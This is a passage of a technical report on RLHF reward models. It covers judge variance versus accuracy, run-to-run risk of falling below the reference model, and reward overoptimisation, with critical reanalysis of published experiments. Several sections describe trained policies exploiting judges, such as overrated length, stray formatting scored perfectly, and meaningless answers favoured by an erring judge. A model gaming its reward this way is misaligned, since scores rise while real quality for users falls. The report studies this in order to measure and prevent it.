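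Accuracy still matters, because an inaccurate judge makes overoptimisation more likely. It matters more for best-of-*n*, which uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate judge is always the best choice there.

The variance depends on which answers a policy is likely to write, so the same judge can work well for training one policy and poorly for another. Suppose answers A and B are equally good, but one judge gives a high score only to A and another only to B. A policy that often writes A and almost never B will learn quickly from the first judge and very slowly from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that often writes B and almost never A.

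Multiplying the scores is not enough to solve the problem. It increases the variance, but it also magnifies the random error in the estimated gradient, and in preliminary experiments it did not change the results. Razin and colleagues left open how best to train a reward model that separates answers more. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) addresses how to use their findings when the reward model is already given.

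### The experiment with six judges

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained copies of Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with different judges. They treated ArmoRM as the gold evaluator and used it to label preference pairs for five new reward models. These differed in how many of their training prompts had pairs of answers written by the reference model itself. The other prompts kept answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth judge from ArmoRM by shrinking the differences between its scores without changing their order. They then put all the scores on a common scale and measured each judge's variance on the reference model's answers:

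| Judge | Variance | Accuracy on the reference model's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own answers | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Shrunken ArmoRM | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

They trained three policies with each judge and correlated the judges' properties with the gain after one pass through the training prompts. Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line fits the data, and Spearman correlation compares only the rankings.

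| Property of the judge | Training judge: Pearson | Training judge: Spearman | Gold evaluator: Pearson | Gold evaluator: Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.834 | 0.714 |
| Accuracy on the reference model's answers | −0.762 | 0.143 | −0.283 | 0.200 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.676 | 0.886 | 0.940 | 0.828 |

Variance predicted the gain in the training judge's own score almost perfectly, but predicted the gain in quality less well. A combination of variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both sets of answers, predicted quality best by both Pearson and Spearman correlation. The shrunken ArmoRM raised quality much more slowly than the less accurate judges. In the first couple of passes, training on one of the trained reward models even improved the gold score more than training on ArmoRM directly.

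These correlations appear to be based on only six judges. Two unrelated rankings of six items would have a Spearman correlation of 0.714 or more about 7% of the time. The five trained reward models rank the same for variance as for accuracy on the reference model's answers, so their results can't show which of the two was responsible. Only the shrunken judge clearly separates variance from accuracy, and it was built to be an extreme case. The experiment is convincing evidence that a model can learn slowly from an accurate judge, but weaker evidence of how much variance matters among ordinary reward models.

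A second experiment used four public reward models and several initial policies. The best reward model for raising the gold score depended on the initial policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance with every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for those gains to carry over to the gold score.

### Accurate judges with nearly constant scores

Xie and colleagues found a similar case in 2026. They compared several judges while training copies of the 4-billion-parameter science model described earlier. Two of the judges were *probes*, small classifiers that read a frozen language model's internal state and estimate whether an answer meets each criterion. A third was a language model that wrote out its verdicts. The table gives each judge's agreement with GPT-4o on a fixed test set, the average standard deviation of its scores within a group, and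 the grade that GPT-4o gave the trained policy:

| Judge | Agreement (F1, maximum 1) | Standard deviation within groups | Groups with all scores above 0.95 | Policy's final grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-billion-parameter probe | 0.835 | 0.032 | 12.5% | 0.643 |
| 8-billion-parameter probe | 0.864 | 0.0005 | 100% | 0.506 |
| 8-billion-parameter written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.102 | 12.5% | 0.594 |

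The larger probe agreed best with GPT-4o on the test set, but training with it produced the worst of the three policies. The probe gave almost all of that policy's answers a perfect score. One of those answers contained repeated stray formatting, and GPT-4o gave it a zero.

Xie and colleagues offer the saturated scores only as a possible explanation for the weaker policy, and they are right to be cautious. They looked at only eight groups of four answers per judge, late in training, and each group came from a policy that had already trained on that judge. The policy may have learned to write answers that the larger probe scores too highly, in which case the saturation would be a result of the training, not the original cause of the problem. Having all three judges score the same answers from the reference model could test this. The written verdicts had the highest standard deviation but did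 not produce the best policy, so more variance was not always better here.

Some judges give top marks too readily from the start. *GRRM* (2026) studies machine translation and finds that a language model scoring one translation at a time often gives the maximum score, which leaves little variance within a group. The paper reports that this happens much less when the judge sees a group of translations together. It therefore helps to check, before a comparison, how many of the reference model's answers already get the top score. If a third of them do, this judge cannot give a higher score to any improvement on those answers.

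### When training magnifies tiny differences

Nearly constant scores don't always stop a policy from changing. GRPO usually subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so small differences can have as much influence as large ones. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, illustrate this with two invented groups of image scores:

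| Raw scores | Standard deviation | Scores after normalising |
|---|---|---|
| 0.360, 0.370, 0.380, 0.390 | 0.0112 | −1.342, −0.447, 0.447, 1.342 |
| 0.366, 0.367, 0.368, 0.369 | 0.0011 | −1.342, −0.447, 0.447, 1.342 |

The normalised scores are identical, although the differences in the second group are ten times smaller and may be only errors in the judge. If those errors have a standard deviation of 0.001, they are about a tenth of the spread in the first group and nearly all of it in the second, where the policy would learn from noise. Sun and colleagues argue that this encourages policies to exploit the judge. They propose dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's, and using a formula that gives large differences extra weight. Their method scored higher than ordinary GRPO training on an image benchmark (0.67 against 0.54 with the larger model), but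 because it changes several things at once, the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing the division.

For right-or-wrong scores, dividing by the standard deviation has a different effect. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* shows that if *k* of *G* answers are correct, the size of a GRPO step is proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

which is the group's standard deviation, even though GRPO has already divided by it. With eight answers, the factor is 0.50 when four are correct, 0.33 when seven are correct and zero when all are. A low standard deviation here means that few answers differ from the rest, so there is less to learn from the group. In the image example, every answer differs from the others, but only by a tiny amount, and dividing by the standard deviation hides how small the differences are.

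*Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) likewise finds that the gradient is largest at a success rate of 0.5. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) cites supporting measurements in which training on questions a model already solved at least 75% of the time improved it much less than training on moderately difficult ones.

Another reason to take raw scores from training logs is that normalised scores have been divided by each group's standard deviation, so they can't show whether the reward model still distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

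### Patterns of mean and variance

The table below compares a policy with its reference model on the same prompts. The variance shown is the within-prompt variance after subtracting repeat-scoring noise. Each pattern describes one trained policy under one judge, and might differ with another training run or judge.

| Mean | Within-prompt variance | Possible causes | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
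| Higher | Lower | Fewer bad answers; sharpening; scores close to the judge's maximum | Compare the worst 5% of answers and the best of 16; count top scores; rescore with a held-out judge |
| Higher | Higher | Occasional success where the reference model always failed; large gains alongside new failures | Compare success rates or score distributions prompt by prompt, then read the lowest-scoring answers |
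| Higher | Similar | A similar improvement in most answers; a feature in most answers that the judge overrates | Use a held-out judge and the length-controlled gain |
| Similar | Lower | Loss of both the best and the worst answers; a lower sampling temperature | Compare both tails; confirm that the sampling settings match |
| Similar | Higher | Better best answers and worse bad ones; a higher sampling temperature | Compare both tails; confirm that the sampling settings match |
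| Lower | Higher | New failures on prompts that the reference model handled well; answers cut off at the length limit | Find the prompts with the largest losses; count the answers that hit the limit |
| Lower | Lower | Consistent failure on more prompts; the same stock answer or refusal every time | Measure how varied the answers are and read the most common ones |
| No longer rising during training | Close to zero on most prompts | Nothing left to learn on these prompts; many prompts that the policy always fails; a judge that cannot separate the answers | Count all-right and all-wrong prompts; draw more answers on the all-wrong ones; try harder prompts and another judge |

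## Variance between training runs and the risk of ending below the reference model

The mean gain of 0.6 in the invented example came from a single trained policy. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the prompts and the answers the policy samples, so a second run of the same recipe would produce a somewhat different policy. Its mean gain might be 0.4, 0.9 or even negative.

### Risk and what it depends on

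*Risk*, as before, is the probability that a newly trained policy fails to improve on the reference model under the true reward. If the gains of repeated runs are roughly bell-shaped, with mean *g* and standard deviation *s*, then

$$\text{risk}=\Phi(-g/s)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. With *g* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.3, the risk is 2.3%. If *s* doubles to 0.6, it rises to 16%.

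A lower variance reduces the risk only if the average gain is positive. With *g* = −0.1, halving *s* from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the risk from 57% to 63%, because fewer runs end above the reference model. A low risk also doesn't imply a useful gain. A recipe with *g* = 0.01 and *s* = 0.003 hardly improves the model, but its risk is only 0.04%.

The risk of ending below the reference model depends on which parts of the training setup change from run to run. Developers might keep the same reward model and change only the random seed, or train a new reward model each time. Training a new reward model usually adds variation, because reward models disagree even when they are trained in the same way on the same data.

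### Why avoiding uncertain answers can lower the risk

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, assume that a reward model's score equals the true reward plus Gaussian noise:

$$\hat R(x,y)=r^*(x,y)+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N\big(0,\sigma^2(x,y)\big)$$

The noise in the reward-model scores has mean zero and is independent across answers, but its variance σ² differs from answer to answer. Training raises the probability of answers with high scores, and some of those scores are high only because of noise. This happens most often with the noisiest answers, so it makes sense to change their probabilities less.

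They illustrate this with three possible answers. The one with the lowest true reward also has the noisiest score, and the reference model chooses each answer a third of the time. Across 1,000 simulated sets of scores, ordinary optimisation produced a policy worse than the reference model 39% of the time. Taking the variances into account reduced this to 0.15%. (That would be one and a half draws out of 1,000, so the figure can't be a simple count.)

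The idea dates from *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024), and a later rewrite, *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, corrects part of the theory. The derivation below includes the requirement that the policy's probabilities sum to one, which the 2025 proof leaves out.

Take one prompt, and let *d*(*y*) be the change in the probability of answer *y*. The changes must sum to zero. Ordinary training, in this simplified model, maximises the estimated gain Σ*R̂d* with a limit on Σ*d*². Variance-aware training puts the limit on Σσ²*d*² instead, so a change to an uncertain answer uses up more of the allowance. For small moves, the solutions are

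$$d_{\text{ordinary}}\propto \hat R-\bar R,\qquad d_{\text{aware}}\propto\frac{\hat R-c}{\sigma^2}$$

Here *R̄* is the plain average of the scores, and *c* is their average weighted by 1/σ². Substituting either solution into the true gain, Σ*r*\**d*, gives a positive multiple of Σ*R̂v*, where the weights *v* sum to zero and do not depend on the noise. For ordinary training, *v* is the true reward minus its plain average. For variance-aware training, *v* = (*r*\* − *c*\*)/σ², where *c*\* is the average true reward weighted by 1/σ².

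A weighted sum of Gaussian scores is itself Gaussian, so the risk is Φ(−*z*), with

$$z(v)=\frac{\sum r^*v}{\sqrt{\sum\sigma^2v^2}}$$

Because the weights sum to zero, subtracting *c*\* from every true reward leaves the numerator unchanged. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\sum (r^*-c^*)\,v=\sum\frac{r^*-c^*}{\sigma}\cdot\sigma v\;\le\;\sqrt{\sum\frac{(r^*-c^*)^2}{\sigma^2}}\;\sqrt{\sum\sigma^2v^2}$$

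Dividing by the last square root shows that *z* can't exceed the other square root. The variance-aware weights reach this maximum, so no other weights give a lower risk.

For example, suppose three answers have true rewards of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and the standard deviations of their noise are 2.0, 0.2 and 0.2. Ordinary training has *z* = 0.50 and a 31% risk of ending below the reference model. Variance-aware training has *z* = 1.81 and a risk of 3.5%. It mostly moves probability from the second answer to the third, both of which have reliable scores.

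The advantage disappears if all the variances are equal, since the two methods then make the same changes. It also depends on good estimates of the variances. In simulations for *Risk-Aware Alignment*, where the largest variances could be 50 times the smallest, ordinary training had a risk of 3.4%. Using the exact variances reduced the risk to 0.8%, and estimating them from five reward models reduced it to 2.3%. With only three reward models, the risk was 5.2%, higher than with ordinary training, which ignores the variances.

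The theorem also applies only to moves small enough that no answer's probability reaches zero. *Risk-Aware Alignment* concedes that whole answers from a language model have such tiny probabilities that no usable training step meets this condition. The theorem therefore motivates the method but does not guarantee that it works for language models. The theory also assumes that the noise averages zero, so it leaves out errors that all the reward models share. If every reward model overrates long answers by the same amount, the error adds no variance, and variance-aware training does not guard against it.

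### The missing threshold in the optimal policy

For actual training, Banerjee and colleagues weight each answer's contribution to the KL divergence by its variance. They claim that the optimal policy is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat R(y)}{\beta\sigma^2(y)}\Big)$$

where π₀ is the reference model. This can't be right, because adding the same constant to every score on a prompt would change the policy. Suppose one answer scores 10 with a variance of 4, another scores 9 with a variance of 1, and β = 1. The reference model chooses them equally often. The formula makes the second answer about 665 times as likely as the first. If the scores are 1 and 0 instead, the formula favours the first answer, even though the difference between them is the same.

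Setting the derivative of the constrained objective to zero gives

$$\hat R(y)-\beta\sigma^2(y)\Big[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+1\Big]-\lambda=0$$

where λ is the multiplier that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi(y)=\frac1e\,\pi_0(y)\exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat R(y)-\lambda}{\beta\sigma^2(y)}\Big)$$

In the ordinary case, the multiplier λ is the same in every answer's exponent, so it becomes part of the normalising constant. Here the formula divides λ by each answer's variance, so λ has to stay, and the exponent needs the score minus a threshold. The published proof drops the threshold by dividing each answer's term by that answer's variance, which changes the objective.

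With the threshold, the second answer gets a probability of 67% with either pair of scores. It is still more likely than the higher-scoring answer because the weighted penalty becomes negative when probability moves from uncertain answers to certain ones. If the scores were equal, the second answer would get 74%. PPO code that treats the penalty as part of the score would leave out this effect. The score in *Risk-Aware Alignment* includes a threshold, the weighted average *c*.

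### The 80-run experiments

Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 ordinary PPO policies and 80 variance-aware ones in each of seven settings. One setting used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Its training score was the average of ten reward models' scores, and the disagreement among those scores was used as the variance. A separate, larger reward model was the gold evaluator.

The other six settings used Qwen2.5-0.5B or Mistral-7B, with a prompted language model as the judge. Its instructions were to represent a diverse population and return a range of likely ratings, from *a* to *b*, for a text's aesthetic value on a scale from 1 to 100. The score used in training was a uniform random draw from this range, with variance (*b* − *a*)²/12.

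The variances in this table are across the 80 policies' average scores. The last column recomputes the reported one-sided test from the published risks.

| Policy and training judge | Variance: ordinary | Variance: aware | Risk: ordinary | Risk: aware | Reported p-value | Recomputed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ten reward models | 0.076 | 0.012 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |
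| Mistral-7B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.028 | 0.19 |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.000003 | 0.000004 |
| Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.038 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.0007 | 0.0006 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.042 | 0.24 |

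Ordinary training had between 2.5 and 9 times the variance of variance-aware training. With 80 runs per method, a ratio above about 1.6 is unlikely to arise by chance if the averages are roughly normally distributed, so this result is convincing. The two methods' mean scores did not differ significantly in any setting.

The evidence for lower risk is weaker. The test divides the difference between two risks by its standard error:

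$$z=\frac{p_1-p_2}{\sqrt{2\,\bar p(1-\bar p)/80}}$$

where *p̄* is the average of the two. For Mistral-7B with Gemini 1.5 Flash, this is 0.07/0.079 = 0.89, which gives a p-value of 0.19 instead of the reported 0.028. Two of the Qwen settings have p-values of 0.24 instead of 0.038 and 0.042. These two settings have identical risks, which with 80 runs can only mean 23 ordinary policies and 19 variance-aware ones at or below the reference model, so their p-values should be identical too. To reach the three reported p-values with these risks, the experiment would have needed roughly 370 to 490 runs per method.

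The other four p-values are close to the reported ones. After a Bonferroni correction for seven tests, three remain significant: GPT-2 and the two settings with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The risk could plausibly still have fallen slightly in the remaining settings, because lower variance reduces risk whenever the average gain is positive.

Reducing the variance between training runs does not always reduce the risk of ending below the reference model. In a 2024 experiment, Banerjee and Gopalan trained 40 GPT-2 policies on film-review prompts with ordinary training and 40 with a variance-aware method. The ordinary policies had an average reward of 0.34 with a variance of 0.06, and the variance-aware ones 0.22 with a variance of 0.012. The reference model averaged 0.19. Banerjee and Gopalan concluded that the variance-aware method was more stable and risk-averse. But if the policies' average rewards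 were normally distributed, a variance-aware policy would have about a 39% chance of ending below the reference model, compared with 27% for an ordinary one. The risk would be higher because the method reduced the average gain over the reference model by a factor of five, as well as the variance.

### What the runs measured

Each of the 80 numbers in a setting is one policy's average score over many prompts, so low variance among them doesn't mean any one policy's answers are consistent.

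Banerjee and colleagues measured the reference model's spread by sampling one answer per prompt, averaging the scores, and repeating this 80 times without retraining the model. This spread comes only from sampling, so it helps estimate how much of the policies' spread is also sampling noise. In the 2024 experiment, the variance was 0.002 for the reference model and 0.06 for ordinary training, so sampling probably explained little of the variance in ordinary training.

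With the prompted judges, the "true" reward was the midpoint of the range that the same judge returned. For example, if the judge rates a flowery text between 40 and 60, training uses random scores that average 50, and the evaluation gives the text exactly 50. If most readers would have given it 20, the experiment could not detect the judge's error. Only the GPT-2 setting had a separate gold evaluator.

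The ordinary policies also improved very little in the prompted settings, by an average of only 0.02 to 0.22 points on the 100-point scale, as estimated from the risks and variances assuming normally distributed gains. The learning rate listed for Qwen2.5-0.5B is about 4,500 times smaller than the one for GPT-2. The model should hardly change at that rate, so either the number is a misprint or the difference in variance between the two methods needs another explanation. The evaluation also appears to use the training prompts.

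In the GPT-2 setting, all 80 runs of each method used the same ten reward models, but the theory defines risk over new draws of the reward model. If the average of the ten models' scores overrated some kind of answer, every run could have learned the same mistake, and the variance between runs would not have reflected it.

*Risk-Aware Alignment* addresses this by keeping the seed fixed and changing the reward model. It trains 20 reward models that share a network but have separate output layers. Each policy learns from one of them, and the other 19 are used to estimate the variance. A separate reward model scores the policies on 128 held-out prompts. With Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary training had a risk of 0.277 when the mean KL divergence was capped at 0.5, and 0.643 when it was capped at 8. With variance-aware training, the risk stayed between 0.047 and 0.070.

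This is a better test of the theory, and the difference is large, but the published numbers don't fit the described sample. There were 20 Qwen policies at the loosest limit according to the text but 69 according to the table of counts, and 0.643 doesn't correspond to a whole number of policies out of either total. The risk of ordinary training at the tightest limit also rises from 0.277 to 0.482 when the ensemble shrinks from 20 reward models to five, even though ordinary training doesn't use the variance estimate. The policies for the smaller ensembles may have been trained on a different selection of reward models. Until these discrepancies are explained, it would be unwise to rely on the exact risks.

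### What three to five runs can show

Few developers can afford 80 runs, and the variation found across a few runs in another study is a poor guide, because variation depends heavily on the model and the measure. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned models with five seeds and found a variance of 12.83 in accuracy on COPA, a causal-reasoning benchmark, or a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), accuracy differed more between three runs of one recipe for a 35-billion-parameter model than it did with any of the changes to the data or recipe that the paper tested, though all three runs reasoned consistently in Greek. The paper sensibly recommends repeating one recipe before comparing different ones.

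Suppose five runs have mean gains of 0.35, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.85. Their average is 0.60 and their standard deviation *s* is 0.19. For the average, the 95% interval uses the *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom:

$$0.60\pm2.776\times\frac{0.19}{\sqrt5}\quad\Rightarrow\quad 0.36\text{ to }0.84$$

The interval for the standard deviation uses the chi-squared distribution:

$$0.19\sqrt{\frac{4}{11.14}}\;\text{ to }\;0.19\sqrt{\frac{4}{0.484}}\quad\Rightarrow\quad 0.11\text{ to }0.55$$

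Both intervals assume that the gains are normally distributed, which five runs are too few to confirm. The developer can say that the recipe improves the judge's score on average, but can't say much about how reliably it does so. With an average gain of 0.60, the risk of a run ending below the reference model would be almost zero if the standard deviation were 0.11, but about 14% if it were 0.55.

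Here is what different numbers of runs allow:

| Runs per recipe | 95% interval for the standard deviation, as a multiple of the observed value | Variance ratio needed for two recipes to differ significantly | 95% upper limit on risk if every run beats the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.28 | 39 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 9.6 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 4.0 | 26% |
| 80 | 0.87 to 1.18 | 1.6 | 3.7% |

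Even the largest variance ratio in the 80-run experiments, 9, would not have been significant with five runs per method. The last column makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the true risk of ending below the reference model were 45%, all five runs would still beat the reference model about 5% of the time, so five successes can't rule out a risk that high. It would take 59 successes in a row to put the upper limit on the risk below 5%.

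Assuming bell-shaped gains gives a more useful estimate, as long as it allows for the uncertainty in *s*. The probability that the next run falls at or below the reference model is roughly the probability that a *t*-distributed variable with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom falls below

$$-\frac{\hat g}{s\sqrt{1+1/n}}$$

*LODESTAR* (2026) reports a similar case, using reinforcement learning to improve how a question-answering system selects its answers. Its three runs beat a fixed baseline by an average of 0.0191, with a standard deviation of 0.0054. Treating 0.0054 as exact would give a new run about a 0.02% chance of falling below the baseline, while the *t* formula gives 4.6%. The 95% interval for the average gain is 0.006 to 0.033, so the improvement looks real even with only three runs.

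The spread between runs also includes noise from sampling answers. In the five-run example, suppose the policies' within-prompt variance is 2. With eight answers to each of 500 prompts, sampling contributes 2/4,000 = 0.0005 to a variance of 0.036, which is negligible. With one answer to each of 128 prompts, it would contribute 0.016, or more than 40% of that variance. An evaluator should subtract the sampling contribution before attributing the rest to differences between runs.

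A few runs can't reliably show which random choice causes the variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five models while changing both the starting weights and the data order, five changing only the weights, and five changing only the order. The standard deviations of the loss were 0.0082, 0.0076 and 0.0072. The 95% interval for the last is 0.0043 to 0.0207, which easily includes the other two. A large difference is easier to detect. In *LODESTAR*, repeating a run with the same seed changed the average score by only 0.0010, so most of the 0.0054 difference between runs with different seeds probably came from the change of seed.

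Developers should also state which stages they repeated. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies of 0.692, 0.677 and 0.672 for three reinforcement learning runs that started from the same checkpoint. It explains that the standard deviation of these accuracies does not include variation from the earlier stages and is not a confidence interval. Similarly, the spread across preference-training runs that reuse the same reward model does not include variation from training the reward model.

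The report should include every run. The best of five runs is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so publishing only that run would add 0.22 to the reported gain in the five-run example. It would also leave readers unable to estimate the variance between runs.

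## Detecting when scores rise and quality does not

Separate training runs can all learn the same mistake from the training judge, so detecting overoptimisation takes evidence from outside that judge.

### Why the highest scores are too high

Suppose a judge's score for an answer equals its true quality plus an error unrelated to that quality. Some answers score high because they are good, and others because the judge erred in their favour. Training on the scores makes both kinds of answer more likely, so it selects for the errors as well as for quality.

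Gao and colleagues give a formula for how much of a high score is real. Let *X* be the true quality, *Z* the error and *X̂* = *X* + *Z* the score. If *X* and *Z* are independent and normally distributed, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat X=\hat x]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(\hat x-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If true quality has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.5, the fraction on the right is 1/1.5, or two thirds. Answers that score 3 points above the mean are then, on average, only 2 points above it in quality, and the other point is error.

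The same fraction, two thirds, applies to the mean gain if training chose between answers only by their scores. A measured mean gain of 0.6 would then correspond to a true gain of 0.4. The loss is smaller relative to a policy trained on true quality at the same KL divergence. By the formula for bell-shaped scores, that policy gains √(2 KL). The policy trained on the noisy judge has a measured gain of √1.5 × √(2 KL), and two thirds of this is a true gain of 0.82 × √(2 KL).

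With errors of this kind, a higher score always predicts a better answer. An answer that scores 6 above average is expected to be 4 above average in quality. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw quality fall as the score rose, so some assumption behind the formula had failed. They think the main cause is that training moves the policy toward answers unlike those the judge learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the judge's training data, the judge could reward length without limit, and the policy would keep lengthening its answers past the point where more text helps.

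A judge can be nearly perfect on the reference model's answers and still cause a collapse. Suppose the reference model writes good answers (quality 1) and poor ones (quality 0) about equally often, and once in 1,000 attempts it writes a meaningless one (quality −1). The judge scores the good and poor answers correctly but gives the meaningless one a 3. It misorders only about one in 500 pairs of the reference model's answers. The optimal policies for different KL coefficients β would be:

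| β | KL divergence | Average score | Average true quality | Meaningless answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.72 | 9% |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 2.19 | −0.22 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 6.7 | 2.96 | −0.96 | 98% |

The score rises in every row. Quality rises at first too, because training also favours good answers over poor ones, but by β = 0.3 the policy is far worse than the reference model.

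Monteiro Paes and colleagues derived how such errors affect the optimal policy. If a judge overrates an answer by *N*, the answer's weight grows by an extra factor of exp(*N*/β). The meaningless answer is overrated by 4, so this factor is about 55 at β = 1 and nearly 500 million at β = 0.2. They also compared a policy trained on the true reward with one trained on the judge at the same β. They concluded that the gap in quality grows as the judge's error increases and as the KL penalty weakens.

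That conclusion holds for the table's example but not for every error. If the errors are independent of quality, exp((*X* + *Z*)/β) factors into exp(*X*/β) × exp(*Z*/β), so training with this judge shifts quality exactly as far as training with a perfect one. The gap at the same β is then zero, however large the errors are, though the policy moves further from the reference model. A judge that halves every score difference without changing the order also causes no gap at very small β, because both policies end up choosing the best answer. The gap depends mostly on which answers the judge gets wrong, and it appears in the table's example even though the root-mean-square error there is only 0.13.

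### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure overoptimisation systematically. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold evaluator. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each judge, using best-of-*n* or PPO. The gold score rose and later fell, while the training judge's score kept rising.

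With *d* = √KL, two simple curves fitted the gold gain *G*:

$$G_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad G_{\text{PPO}}=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the judge. (The paper calls them α and β, but this report already uses β for the KL coefficient.) The best-of-*n* gain peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and falls to zero at *d* = *a*/*b*, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The PPO gain peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1) and falls to zero at a KL divergence about 7.4 times higher. If *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, the best-of-*n* gain peaks at 6.25 nats and falls to zero at 25 nats.

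Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve using data up to *n* = 1,000 (about 6 nats of KL divergence), and the curve then correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The PPO curve has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right for very small changes from the reference model.

Larger judges did better under both methods. The constant *b* fell smoothly as the judge grew, which makes the peak higher and later. More preference data also helped, although judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not change the gold score, but training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

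The gold score of a policy with 6 billion parameters rose less than the smaller policy's because it started higher, but it peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty to PPO worked like stopping early. At any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, while the training judge's score was higher with it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

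PPO also used far more KL divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so a divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the training judge's score rather than against KL divergence.

Training a new judge on fresh answers partway through should delay the fall. Suppose *k* rounds each cover a distance of *d*/*k*, and *a* and *b* stay the same. Adding up the PPO gains gives

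$$k\cdot\frac dk\Big(a-b\ln\frac dk\Big)=d\,(a-b\ln d)+b\,d\ln k$$

so the extra gain is *bd* ln *k*. This is a prediction that Gao and colleagues did not test, and it can't hold for very large *k*. It does give a reason for the practice at Meta, where the Llama 2 team kept collecting new comparisons from the latest policy.

The same problem occurs with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones, and the win rate again rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With a weak penalty, most of the largest models peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO, one of the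 related methods, showed little or no decline at the largest size.

Controlling for length did not remove the decline. The reward implicit in a DPO policy did not help detect it either, because the reward's accuracy in ranking pairs of answers had almost no relation to the win rate. Checking a DPO policy therefore requires a separate judge from the start. The PPO curve fitted these win rates well, but Rafailov and colleagues found that a parabola in √KL, the shape of the best-of-*n* curve, fitted about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall.

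### How much optimisation a preference dataset supports

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. In their model, the possible answers have independent, normally distributed qualities with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a fraction *p* of them relevant. With *M* comparisons, no policy within a KL divergence of *K* can gain more than

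$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The first term is again the limit for bell-shaped scores. The second comes from the number of answers in the data. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2*pM*. The best of *N* normal draws is at most about σ√(2 ln *N*) above average.

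The allowed divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons should raise it by only ln 10, or 2.3 nats. If *p* = 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the limit on the gain by 11%, from 4.45σ to 4.94σ.

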